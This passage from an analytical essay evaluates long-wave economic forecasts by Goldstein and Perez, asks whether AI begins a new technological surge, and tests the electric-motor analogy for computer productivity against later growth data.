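
Goldstein acknowledged that his dates were imprecise. He put the upturn in production in the mid-1990s, but thought the late 1980s or late 1990s about equally plausible. In 2004 he said he would now choose 1992. That date fits the 12-year lag in his idealised wave, but it was also the first year of recovery after a recession. Growth averaged 2.6% a year from 1991 to 2000, slower than the 3.1% average during the previous recovery, from 1982 to 1990.

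Goldstein's inflation forecast was wrong if prices were due to turn up in 2005, but narrowly right if the upturn was due in 2010, the date in his 1988 book. Inflation averaged 2.4% a year in the 15 years before 2010 and 2.6% in the 15 years after.

For war, his own table of peak wars shows how often a vague forecast would succeed by luck. It lists ten between 1495 and 1945, some lasting more than a decade. These are the chances that a period picked at random from those years would include at least part of one:

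| Length of period | Corresponding forecast | Chance of including a peak war |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | "Danger zone" of about 2000 to 2030 | 78% |
| 16 years | Dangerous phase, 2015 to 2030 | 51% |
| 5 years | Peak in the late 2020s | 28% |

If great powers still fought as often as they did before 1945, a major war between 2000 and 2030 would therefore be very weak evidence for the theory. A war in the late 2020s would be stronger evidence, although even a random guess would have had a better than one in four chance of being right. Someone in 1989 who looked only at the decades since the Korean War would have forecast no great-power war, and that forecast has been right so far.

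There are also too few waves to learn much from. Only about half a wave had passed between the price peak of 1980 and Goldstein's self-assessment, so each turning point had occurred at most once. Getting two forecasts out of three right is also weak evidence, because if each had an even chance of coming true, coin tosses would get at least two right half the time.

### The small part played by technology

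Goldstein's two clear successes in the 1990s, his forecasts of low inflation and falling military spending, depended little on technology. In his theory, inflation stays low mainly because no big war drives prices up, and military spending falls because the great powers have run out of money. New technology matters most for growth, which was his least accurate forecast. Output per hour in the United States grew faster for some years after 1995, which fits his forecast better than GDP per head does, but he did not use that measure.

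When Goldstein included innovation in his vector autoregression, using Haustein and Neuwirth's list, he found no significant relationship between it and any other variable. He suggested that poor data might be the reason and dropped innovation from the model. The effect of war on innovation also puzzled him. The economist van Duijn had argued that the innovations of the 1930s and 1940s clustered around the Second World War, not the Depression, and Kleinknecht had linked 37 of 120 innovations to armament. If war encourages innovation, the two should rise together, but in Goldstein's sequence innovation turns down at about the time war turns up.

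Goldstein named the technologies he expected to lead the next upswing: telecommunications, computers and perhaps biotechnology. The first two were good choices but fairly safe ones by the late 1980s, and Marchetti had made much the same choice in 1980. Goldstein also used the long wave to forecast that innovation would peak around 1999, stagnate during the expansion phase and be low during the war phase. That would make the years from about 2001 to 2030 a poor time for new technology, but they have already produced the smartphone, messenger-RNA vaccines and large language models. A few examples can't replace a count of innovations, but anyone who had used Goldstein's wave to date the rise of AI would have expected it in the 1990s or after 2030.

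## Perez's forecast of a golden age after the dot-com crash

Unlike Goldstein, Carlota Perez makes technology central to her theory. Her book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* came out in 2002, in the slump after the dot-com boom. The Nasdaq, the US exchange where most internet companies traded, had lost about three-quarters of its value, and many investors had concluded that the excitement was a mistake. Perez argued that the information technology revolution was only about halfway through and the better half was still to come.

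### From big bang to golden age

In Perez's scheme, each surge grows out of the exhaustion of the last. After 50 or 60 years the old industries have saturated their markets and have few ways left to raise productivity, so profits fall and financiers look elsewhere. According to *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (Perez, 2009), a "big bang", such as Intel's microprocessor, then shows that a new technology could make extraordinary profits. For the next two or three decades, the installation period, financiers pay for experiments with it, and competition forces older industries to modernise. The early successes attract more money than good projects can absorb. Investors start buying shares to resell rather than for the dividends, and a bubble forms.

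Perez thinks a bubble is useful because it funds a network that remains after the investors lose their money. A railway or telephone network usually has to cover a lot of ground before it becomes profitable, which deters investors who want a steady income but not speculators who hope to sell in a few months. In 1847, at the peak of Britain's railway mania, railways absorbed nearly 55% of the country's fixed investment.

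The crash opens the turning point, a time of recession and unrest. Heavy losses and revelations of fraud make the public angry enough for politicians to restrain finance. Control of investment then passes to what Perez calls production capital, firms that earn their money by selling goods and services and can plan years ahead. Governments also spread income more widely, which creates customers for the new industries. After the Second World War, for example, the welfare state and suburban housing helped workers buy cars and electrical appliances. This deployment period, or golden age, lasts two or three decades, until the technologies mature.

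The dates below combine the 2009 paper with the later essay in which Perez explained her break with long waves.

| Surge | Big bang | Crash | End of turning point | Golden age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisation and canals | 1771 | 1793 | 1797 | Great British leap |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | 1847 | 1850 | Victorian boom |
| Steel and heavy engineering | 1875 | 1890–93 | 1895 | Belle Époque |
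| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908 | 1929 | 1933 (Europe), 1943 (US) | Post-war boom |
| Information technology | 1971 | 2000 and 2007–08 | ? | ? |

Perez's dates for the golden ages vary considerably. In a 2025 interview with the economist Amir Lebdioui, she dated the Belle Époque from 1871 to 1914, which would mean that golden age started four years before the 1875 big bang of its own surge.

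### What the book implied in 2002

The earlier turning points in the table lasted between two and 14 years. If the one that followed the crash of 2000 lasted as long, the golden age would have started between 2002 and 2014. At least one early reader, the economist W. Brian Arthur, took the work as a forecast. In March 2002 he wrote that, if Perez and her colleagues were right, the golden age "has yet to come", according to a quotation on Perez's website.

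Perez made the forecast conditional from the start, rather than adding the condition later to excuse a failure. The technology newsletter Stratechery quotes a passage from the book in which the golden age "can follow, depending on the institutional and social choices made".

Perez was right that information technology would keep spreading. By 2021, as Stratechery points out, more than four billion people had internet access, and some of the best investments of the previous 15 years had been in large, established companies such as Apple and Microsoft. That fits her idea of production capital taking over. In the book's postscript, she also argued that the best hope for growth was to bring more countries into the world economy, and China's output per head more than doubled over the following decade.

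However, a forecaster looking only at the adoption figures would have expected internet and mobile phone use to keep spreading. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates that about 7% of the world's population used the internet in 2000 and 11% in 2002. The number of internet users therefore grew by more than half while share prices were collapsing. Mobile subscriptions rose from about 12 to 18 per 100 people over the same period.

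The next table compares two methods a forecaster could have used with only those two years of data. One continues the straight line, and the other fits a logistic S-curve with a ceiling of 100. The ceiling was a guess in both cases.

| | Straight line | S-curve | Outcome (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users, 2010 | 27% | 47% | 29% |
| Internet users, 2020 | 47% | 91% | 60% |
| Mobile subscriptions per 100 people, 2010 | 42 | 60 | 77 |
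| Mobile subscriptions per 100 people, 2020 | 72 | 94 | Over 100 |

The straight line was better for the internet and the S-curve was better for mobile phones, although its ceiling was too low because many people have more than one subscription. Neither method was very accurate, but both forecast large increases. Perez gave no figures for adoption, so nobody can show that she did better than either. Her theory was a useful corrective for people who took the fall in share prices as a sign that the technology had failed, but people who looked at the number of users didn't need it.

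### Two bubbles counted as one

By 2005 Perez thought the Nasdaq crash had been too small. In *Carlota Perez*, a strategy+business interview from that year, she expected "a jolt or two" and then probably a great boom, and warned that bursting housing bubbles could bring down the whole world economy. The financial crisis of 2007–08 made the housing warning one of her best forecasts, although she gave no date and listed a collapse in China and trouble at American hedge funds as other possible causes. In her 2009 paper, she credits the economists Robert Shiller and Nouriel Roubini with warnings about housing and systemic risk.

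In that paper she treated the two crashes as one event in two stages, equivalent to the single crash of 1929. She argued that the first had not led to reform because the losses fell mostly on the Nasdaq and cheap credit cut the recession short. Scandals at companies such as Enron also turned public anger on corporate managers instead of finance, while China and the former Soviet bloc provided new markets and cheap goods. After the second crash, she had little doubt that events were "likely to follow the script" and help bring about the reforms needed for deployment, but she warned that resistance from the financial sector could be formidable.

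The paper's explanation of why so little reform followed the 2000 crash is plausible, but much of its evidence shows how different the two bubbles were. Technology companies made up 40–60% of new stock market listings in the first bubble and about 20% in the second, when financial companies took their place. Real interest rates were 6–7% during the first, and investors borrowed anyway because they expected large profits from technology. During the second, rates were the lowest since the 1970s, and investors used cheap credit to buy whatever assets they could find. By Perez's own definition, only the first was a major technology bubble. Treating the two as one episode let her count the wait for a golden age from 2008 instead of 2000. It is hard to believe that anyone who wasn't expecting a golden age would have classed a mortgage crisis as the second half of the internet boom.

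Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive, wrote in 2024 that he had repeatedly asked Perez when deployment would begin, and that she kept telling him the necessary financial corrections had not yet happened. In *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age?*, a strategy+business discussion from about 2017, she suggested that the older generation had been slower to hand over power because people now live longer. She also thought a third crash was plausible.

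In June 2022 she published a longer explanation of the delay. Carlota Perez's website's *Articles and Blogs* summarises it as three reasons in the nature of the revolution and three in its context, with China and global finance as the main ones. The newsletter Just Two Things, in *29 June 2022. Innovation* (2022), lists all six:

- The new technology replaces mental labour instead of manual labour.
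- The revolution is global and therefore more complicated.
- Its infrastructure arrived late.
- Global finance is too powerful.
- Old politicians hold on to power.
- China has changed the context.

Some of these reasons may be correct, but none helped anyone forecast the delay. The steel surge was also global, and in Perez's table its turning point lasted only about five years. China's role in the argument has also changed. In 2002 its growth was part of the hope for a golden age, in 2005 it was a "miracle cure" that prevented a recession, and by 2022 it was one of the main reasons for the delay. These can all be true, since a boom in China could help growth while reducing the pressure for reform, but they leave a forecaster unsure whether China's growth will bring the golden age sooner or later.

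### Growth and inequality since 2002

American GDP per head grew by about 1.4% a year from 2002 to 2024, compared with about 2.5% in the post-war golden age of 1950 to 1973 and around 2% in the 1990s. A forecast that the 1990s rate would continue would have been too high, and a forecast of a golden age would have been further off. Perez hoped for a global golden age, and China and many other poor countries did grow much faster, but without the restraint of finance that her scheme requires.

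Inequality did not fall either. In the discussion of about 2017, Perez said that the richest 1% received 25% of all income, as in the 1920s, compared with 10% in the 1950s. The Gini index, a broader measure, is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. The US Census Bureau's Gini index for household income rose from 0.46 in 2002 to 0.49 in 2022.

In 2005, Perez said the golden age would be closer "when salaries can buy houses again", among other signs. The typical existing American house cost nearly five years of typical household income both that year, near the peak of the housing bubble, and in 2024.

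Perez agrees that the golden age has not come, but some of her readers think the deployment period has. Ben Thompson of Stratechery suggested in 2021 that the two decades after the dot-com crash had been the golden age and that the surge was now mature, with a few dominant companies, saturated markets and profits that had no obvious use. Just Two Things also puts the surge near its end, and argues that deployment created plenty of wealth but workers did not share in it. It points out that the canal surge's deployment period was a time of wage suppression and unrest, and that inequality was extreme during the steel surge's deployment period.

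On this reading, Perez's timing holds, but only if we drop the claim that a golden age brings broad gains, which are what most people want to forecast. And if two of the first four golden ages were harsh for workers, the post-war boom looks more like an exception than the normal second half of a surge.

Francisco Louçã, who wrote a history of technological revolutions with Freeman, asks in *As Time Went By* (2019) why the downswing of the fourth long wave has lasted since the 1970s. People working with closely related theories have variously placed the years around 2020 in the fourth wave's downswing, at the fifth surge's turning point or in its maturity.

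### What would count against the scheme

Perez replies that technology makes a golden age possible, but whether it happens depends on politics. In Lebdioui (2025), *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*, she denies being a technological determinist and says that governments must steer investment in directions that benefit society. This is a sensible reading of history. The post-war boom would have been very different without the welfare state, and Perez points out that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union also used mass production.

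The scheme's value as a forecast depends on what causes the political choices. In the 2009 paper they are largely a product of the cycle, because a crash causes the anger that leads to reform. Perez similarly told Lebdioui that financial excess leads to unrest and populism, which bring forward the leaders who start golden ages. If so, the lack of a golden age 18 years after the 2008 crash counts against the scheme. If the cycle doesn't determine the choices, the lack of a golden age isn't evidence against the scheme, but the scheme can't predict one either.

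Someone could still test the conditional forecast, that adequate reform after a crash produces a golden age, if they said beforehand how much reform is adequate. Perez has named some measures, such as higher taxes on assets sold within five years, but no threshold. In 2025 she called the European Union's Green Deal and the US Inflation Reduction Act "isolated patches" within the old framework. She may be right, but if she judges whether a reform was adequate only after seeing the results, no failure can count against the forecast.

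Several observations would be awkward for her:

- A decade of fast, widely shared growth while finance remained lightly regulated would contradict the claim that golden ages need the state to restrain it.
- A decade of weak growth after governments had adopted her main proposals would contradict the claim that such reforms release the technology's potential.
- The start of a sixth revolution before the fifth had enjoyed its golden age would break the sequence.

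The timing already fits Perez's scheme poorly. According to strategy+business, her longest completed turning point lasted 17 years, so even a count from 2008 has the golden age starting by 2025. If the post-war boom is dated from 1950, as she dated it with Lebdioui, the longest turning point becomes 21 years and the latest start 2029. She acknowledges that both the installation period and the turning point have now lasted longer than any before them. In 2009 she also wrote that a revolution takes 50 to 60 years to exhaust its potential, which for information technology means between 2021 and 2031. A golden age that began in 2027 and lasted the usual two or three decades would run far past that. Perez answers that the regularities lie in the type of process and not in the dates, but this gives up the part of the scheme a forecaster would use to predict when anything will happen.

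### AI as the end of one surge or the start of another

In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) treats AI as part of the information technology surge. No single technology can be a revolution in her sense, and AI depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors. She compares AI to plastics, which spread into almost every industry from the 1930s but belonged to the age of oil and mass production.

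Perez acknowledges that most people see AI as the start of a new revolution, which would be the sixth. In her history, cheap steel appeared in the middle of the railway surge and improved its trains and ships, then became the basis of the next surge. She allows that AI could likewise prepare the way for a sixth revolution, perhaps together with biotechnology and new materials. In the 1860s, nobody could have told from the technology alone whether steel belonged to the age of railways or to an age of its own, and the same may be true of AI now.

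The choice makes a large difference to the forecast. In the first five surges, the first major crash came 15 to 29 years after the big bang. If AI started a sixth surge with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 as its big bang, the crash would come between 2037 and 2051. Adding a turning point of two to 17 years puts the start of broad gains between 2039 and 2068. Counting instead from 2012, when neural networks made a breakthrough in image recognition, would move all these dates ten years earlier.

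| | Fifth surge, still at its turning point (Perez) | Fifth surge, near its end | Start of a sixth surge in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major crash | Probably soon, before the golden age | Not required | 2037–2051, with smaller ones possible earlier |
| Adoption | Fast, because networks and skills exist | Fast, for the same reason | Two or three decades of experiment and upheaval |
| Broad gains | Soon after a crash, if governments act | Limited, as the surge is running out | Beginning between 2039 and 2068 |

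A forecaster could therefore accept every surge, phase and date in Perez's history and still expect broad gains from AI in either 2030 or 2060, depending on whether they place AI in the fifth surge or a sixth. The choice also affects the scheme itself, because if a sixth surge began in 2022, the fifth either had its golden age without Perez noticing or never had one. Keeping AI in the fifth surge avoids both conclusions.

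The speed of early adoption doesn't show whether generative AI belongs to the fifth surge or begins a new revolution. Generative AI reached a mass market within months, but chatbots would have spread quickly in either case because they run on phones and computers that people already own. A better test is how long firms take to reorganise their work around AI, which will take years to observe.

A crash would not settle whether AI has started a sixth surge either. In The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025), Perez says she has "not seen a golden age happening without a crash" and fears that an AI bust could set off wider financial trouble. A crash in 2027 would fit her placement of AI. But she also says that smaller booms and busts often precede the main bubble, so supporters of a sixth surge could count the crash as one of those. If there were no crash in the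 next few years, they could say that the main one wasn't due until the late 2030s. AI investment was still growing rapidly in November 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026).

Past booms offer a simpler way to forecast a crash. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, report that three in four technology booms that needed a physical buildout ended in a bust, based on about 200 such booms over three centuries. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. A forecast based on this rate also relies on a group, but the group is large and the forecast requires no theory of surges. Compared with forecasting 75%, being certain of an AI crash would lower a forecaster's squared error by only 0.06 if the crash came, and raise it by 0.44 if it didn't.

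Warren and Gildea also note that the companies building AI infrastructure rely on outside money, much of it debt, as companies did in many past booms that ended in busts. But in those booms, companies built before they had paying customers, whereas Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. Revenue would have to grow by 64% a year to also cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years.

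## The electric motor as a guide to the computer's productivity effects

Perez expects the benefits of a technological revolution to come only after a crash and political reform. Economists who use the concept of a general purpose technology usually explain the delay in more practical terms, saying that firms must rearrange their work before they benefit from the technology. Their favourite example is the electric motor, which many have used since about 1990 to judge how computers would affect productivity.

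The comparison caught on because computers seemed to be adding little to productivity. US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only 1.3% a year from 1973 to 1995, although firms kept buying more computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, answered that someone in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electricity.

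### From shafts to motors

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts carried the power from this line shaft to shorter shafts and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983), the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were working, a breakdown could stop the entire factory, and workers in a large plant had thousands of drip oilers to fill.

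Factory owners first used electric motors in the 1880s to replace the steam engine. The motor turned the same line shaft, and nothing else changed. In the 1890s some owners switched to group drive, in which each of several motors turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 workshops. The managers could now stop the shafts in an idle workshop.

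Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But energy made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so this saved at most 0.75% of total costs. The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Most engineers in the 1890s thought this wasteful for all but the biggest machines. Each motor had to be big enough for its own machine's heaviest load, so the motors together often needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor driving the whole group.

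Unit drive prevailed because it improved the rest of the factory. With no shafts overhead, owners could place machines in the order of the work, move one without stopping the others, carry materials by crane, and put up lighter buildings. Manufacturers who had switched to electric driving often reported 20 or 30% more output with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers, according to a 1901 summary by F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University.

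Most manufacturers still waited, and *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains why. A factory built for steam could run for decades, and scrapping a serviceable one didn't pay. Electricity from the public supply became much cheaper only after about 1914. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms built new plants around unit drive. Electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

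Total factor productivity (output per unit of all measured inputs) in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause, and output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most. The effect on the whole economy was smaller, with total factor productivity in the private economy rising by 22% over the decade, or 2% a year, compared with 76% in manufacturing.

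A forecaster in 1919 could have predicted the spread of electric power quite well from its past growth. Devine puts electricity's share of power at 25% in 1909, and by 1919 it was about half, so the ratio of electric to other power had roughly tripled in ten years, from 1/3 to about 1. On an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, the ratio would triple again to about 3 by 1929, or a share of 75%. A straight line gives about the same answer, and both are close to the actual share. Past productivity growth would have been useless for forecasting productivity, which grew more than five times as fast as the trend in the 1920s.

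### Dearer labour and the British comparison

David and Wright attribute only part of the surge to electricity. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year were arriving in the United States. The war stopped them, and new laws in the early 1920s kept most of them out. After 1920, the hourly wage of industrial workers, adjusted for inflation, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively, tried harder to keep their workers, and had more reason to get more output from each hour of work.

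The two causes probably reinforced each other. If firms had merely been replacing expensive workers with machines, output per hour would have risen while output per unit of capital fell. But in the 1920s the two measures tended to rise together, industry by industry. An unreliable worker disrupts a fast, tightly linked production line more than a row of separate machines, so electrification also made steady, experienced workers more valuable. David and Wright add in a later version of the paper, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), that a new technology's impact typically depends on such coincidences of timing.

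British factories electrified later than American ones but had about caught up by the end of the 1930s, so Britain provides a check on the American case. Total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% in 1924–37. On a comparable measure, American growth rose from 0.7% a year in 1889–1909 to 5.3% in 1919–29, then fell to about 2% in 1929–37. The British acceleration was less than a third as large as the American one.

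Higher wages can't explain that gap on their own, because real wages had jumped in Britain too. David and Wright point to American managers' long experience of high wages and to a growing supply of high-school graduates, while British apprenticeships were declining and nothing had replaced them. British industry was also losing its export markets and struggling with an overvalued pound.

This is a problem for using electrification to forecast the computer's effects. Someone in 1929 who used the American surge as a guide to Britain would have expected far too much, even though the technology and the kind of factory were the same and the two cases were only a few years apart. Using motors in the 1920s as a guide to computers in the 1990s means comparing different technologies about seventy years apart.

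### What David's analogy predicted

David published his argument in 1990 as *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). The newsletter post *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* reprints a passage in which he observes that people in 1900 were about as far in time from Edison's lamp and first power stations as people in 1990 were from the first memory chips and microprocessors. Electric lighting and motors did not reach half of their potential users until around the 1920s, and they did not affect productivity growth before then. In a longer version, *Computer and Dynamo*, he calls both machines "general purpose engines".

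His point concerns how to read slow growth. Suppose an economist is weighing whether computers will transform the economy or turn out to be a minor improvement. By Bayes' rule, a stretch of slow growth changes the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × P(slow growth | transformative) / P(slow growth | minor)

If transformative technologies raised productivity at once, the chance of slow productivity growth might be 10% if the computer were transformative and 90% if it were minor. Solow's remark that computers weren't showing up in the productivity statistics would then cut the odds that the computer is transformative to a ninth of what they were. David argued that slow growth is normal in the early decades of even a transformative technology. If his argument raises the 10% to 80%, Solow's remark lowers the odds by only about a tenth.

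That is a good answer to Solow, but it gives no reason to think computers are more likely to be transformative. It also weakens with time, since slow growth after 60 years would be harder to excuse than slow growth after 20, and we can't work out how quickly from a single earlier case.

In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), David calls himself a "cautious optimist" and says he has held this view since 1989. He thought the very slow productivity growth of the previous two decades was unlikely to persist, and that a strong recovery might well come if firms and governments managed the reorganisation and training properly. He expected the changes to take decades and did not think the market guaranteed them.

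Labour productivity did recover, growing by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, according to an essay by the economist Chad Syverson for the Economic Innovation Group (2026). Someone who had extrapolated the 1.3% trend in 1990 would have missed this, and David deserves credit for doubting that the trend would last. But he did not predict when growth would recover or by how much. A forecaster who knew nothing about the dynamo might also have expected growth to return eventually to the 2.8% of the post-war decades.

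By 1999 other people were drawing more precise forecasts from the analogy, and David and Wright objected. They thought history could justify patience with computers, but could not show that a productivity surge must come or how fast computers would spread, because both depended on decisions that firms and governments had yet to make. They still saw the analogy's appeal. By their estimate, the economy of the late 1980s had computerised about as far as American manufacturing had electrified by the start of the century. Computers' share of the services that firms got from their equipment was also growing at almost exactly the rate at which small motors had spread from 1899 to 1914, but they thought the match was probably a coincidence.

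They were right to object, because the analogy, taken literally, gets the timing of fast and slow growth backwards. If 1990 corresponds to 1900, as in David's comparison, the surge of 1919–29 corresponds to 2009–19. But Syverson puts labour productivity growth in the 2010s at about 1.5% a year, half the rate of the 1995–2004 boom. That boom corresponds to 1905–14, when American factories still ran mostly on steam and manufacturing productivity was growing slowly.

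David and Wright used the electric motor more loosely, to ask what was holding computers back. They compared the office personal computer of the 1980s to group drive. Firms added it to the mainframes they already had, often used it as little more than a terminal, and did not reorganise the work. They saw more promise in hand-held devices built for particular tasks, company-wide networks and the internet, all of which pushed firms to redesign their workflows. All three spread enormously over the next 20 years, but productivity growth was slow for most of that time.

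### Forecasts from 2002 and 2013

By 2002 productivity had been growing quickly for seven years, and economists wanted to know whether this would last. DeLong (2003), in *Productivity Growth in the 2000s*, a paper for a conference in April 2002, bet that growth over the next ten years or so would be as fast as it had been since 1995, or faster. People sometimes count this as a forecast from the dynamo, but the main argument relied on data about information technology itself. It used growth accounting, a method that divides growth among its sources. In DeLong's model, information technology adds this much to the long-run growth of labour productivity:

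boost = sπ/w + xπ

Here π is the yearly fall in the price of information technology relative to other goods, s is the share of national income that this equipment earns, w is labour's share, and x is the share of GDP that firms spend on it. The first term is the gain from giving each worker more equipment, and the second is the gain from producing the equipment more cheaply. DeLong used π = 10%, s = 7%, w = 60% and x = 6%, which gives 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8 percentage points a year. That was more than the whole acceleration since 1995, so the model gave no reason to expect a slowdown.

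DeLong gave the analogy with electricity as one of four reasons why growth might be even faster. In his summary of David, firms first buy the new equipment and only later learn to use it well, and in 2002 most of that learning was still to come. DeLong also used the concept of a general purpose technology to argue that demand for computing would keep growing, because each fall in its price had brought new uses.

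In DeLong's simulations, the same rate of technological improvement in one industry can raise productivity in the whole economy by very different amounts, depending on how strongly demand responds to price. The industry starts with 2% of spending, and in one set of simulations its productivity grows five percentage points a year faster than the rest of the economy's for 40 years. If a 1% price cut raises sales by 0.5%, the industry's share of spending shrinks, and productivity in the whole economy ends up 2.5% higher than it would have been without the industry. If the same price cut raises sales by 4%, the industry grows to make up most of the economy, and productivity ends up 113% higher.

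Labour productivity grew by about 2% a year from 2002 to 2012, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. DeLong's forecast was no better than assuming that the 2.8% trend since 1995 would continue. The average since 1947, which works out at 2.2% from the growth rates in DeLong's own paper, would have been much closer. Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh, who had also used growth accounting, made the same mistake of expecting productivity to keep growing at its recent pace.

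DeLong had said that a sharp slowdown in technical progress in computing was among the developments that would upset the forecast, but he saw no technological reason to expect one. In the formula, the boost is proportional to π, the rate at which prices fall, so if prices fell by 5% a year instead of 10%, the boost would shrink from 1.8 points to 0.9. Official price indexes did record slower falls after the mid-2000s, though economists disagree about how much to trust these indexes.

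*Will History Repeat Itself?* (Syverson 2013) compared labour productivity growth in the computer era with growth during electrification. Growth slowed in 2004–12, as it had at roughly the same stage of the electric era, when a second acceleration followed. Syverson asked whether that would happen again. If history had repeated itself closely, growth would have picked up soon after 2012, but it had not done so by 2019. Growth since mid-2022 has been faster, at about 2.2% a year, but that is too late for a close match.

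Even a better match would have been weak evidence. The electric era provides only one example of a second acceleration, and it spans a world war and the Great Depression, either of which could have changed productivity for reasons unrelated to motors. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson also note in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* that the recent slowdown occurred throughout the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These countries did not all adopt computers at the same speed. If countries slow down at a certain stage of adopting a technology, the dates of their slowdowns should have varied more, as the dates of electrification did between America and Britain.

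Syverson was commenting on *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013), a growth-accounting paper by David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. They found that information technology was still adding to productivity growth, though less than in 1995–2004, and argued that chips were improving faster than official prices implied. Their central projection was productivity growth of about 1.75% a year, and they saw a reasonable chance of a return to the long-run average of 2.25% or more.

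| Forecast | Main basis | Growth forecast | Recent trend | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeLong, 2002 | Growth accounting | 2.8% or more | 2.8% | About 2%, 2002–12 |
| Syverson, 2013 | Electric era | Acceleration, if history repeated itself | About 1.5% | About 1.5% in the 2010s |
| Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013 | Growth accounting | About 1.75% | About 1.5% | About 1.5% in the 2010s |

The 2013 growth-accounting forecast was more accurate than the 2002 one, but this is poor evidence that the method can predict changes in trend. Both forecasts were fairly close to the recent trend, which changed after the first and continued after the second. No simple baseline did better both times either, because the long-run average that would have improved on DeLong's forecast was too high for the 2010s.

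Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, was the best-known pessimist. In 2002, as DeLong reports, he argued that the boom came mostly from making computers and buying more of them, and that there was little sign of firms elsewhere becoming more efficient. In *U.S. Productivity Growth*, Gordon (2013) pointed out that manufacturing productivity grew rapidly between 1996 and 2004, but that manufacturing had shrunk to a tenth of the economy and productivity growth in the rest was much weaker. In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, he forecast that labour productivity would grow by about 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040. Up to 2019 this was a little too low, but closer than a forecast of a second acceleration would have been. The faster growth since 2022 counts against his forecast, which still has many years to run.

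Gordon (2016), in *Comments on Daniel Sichel's Review Article*, also compares computers with electricity but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from David's. He notes that total factor productivity has grown only about a third as fast since 1970 as it did from 1920 to 1970. He attributes the earlier growth to a set of "Great Inventions", led by electricity and the internal combustion engine, that transformed both work and home life, and he thinks the digital revolution changed a narrower part of life. David emphasized the long delay before electricity's large productivity gains, whereas Gordon thinks those gains were too large for computers to match. A forecaster could accept both accounts of the 1920s and still not know whose conclusion about computers to accept.

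### Models with and without a slump

Early formal models of general purpose technologies seemed to imply a definite path for productivity, which might have settled the matter. In the model that Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg published in 1998, a new general purpose technology is useless at first because nobody has developed the components and methods that go with it. People leave production to develop them, so output falls or grows more slowly. Once enough components exist, firms switch to the new technology and output surges. Other models of the time produced a similar pattern in other ways, for example by having the new technology make old machines and skills obsolete.

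David and Wright noted in 1999 that even very simplified models readily produced alternating slow and fast phases, and that nearly all the mechanisms in them had a counterpart in American electrification. This fit gives the analogy little independent support because, as Bekar and colleagues found, theorists designed the early models to produce that pattern, and later models don't require a slump or a surge.

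One reason is that technologies overlap. Suppose each new one lowers measured growth by 0.5 percentage points for its first 20 years, while firms adapt to it, and raises growth by 1 point for the next 20. A single technology would cause a slump followed by a surge. But if a new one arrives every 20 years, the slump from each coincides with the surge from the one before, and growth stays 0.5 points higher. The adaptation would not be visible in the national figures, even though it is just as slow and expensive.

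Overlap also seems to be normal. Lipsey and his colleagues' list of general purpose technologies runs from the waterwheel and steam to lasers and the internet, and includes ways of organising work such as mass production. David and Wright worried that history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. They suggested treating some as branches of others, and treated Ford's assembly line as a branch of electrification. That is reasonable, but whether a slump and a surge appear at all then depends partly on what the forecaster chooses to count.

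If the later models are right, a forecaster can't conclude that productivity will visibly accelerate, or when, just because something is a general purpose technology. A slow decade therefore doesn't show that a technology isn't one. Economists who treat a productivity surge as proof that computers were a general purpose technology, or the lack of a surge as proof that they weren't, are testing the early models.

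The claim that progress in the technology makes its users more productive is easier to test. Susanto Basu, an economist then at the University of Michigan, tested it in a comment published with DeLong's paper. Unlike Gordon, he adjusted for the unrecorded work of installing new equipment. He estimated that technical change sped up by 1.9 points in the late 1990s, and that 1.6 of those points came from industries that did not make computers or telecommunications equipment. One would expect this if users were learning to exploit computers. But he found no strong or stable relationship between technical progress in the computer-making industries and later progress in the others.

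Basu thought his data might be too coarse to reveal the link, and a dozen years of industry figures is not much data. But even a forecaster in 2002 who knew exactly how fast chips would improve would have had no reliable way to turn that knowledge into a forecast for shops, banks or hospitals.

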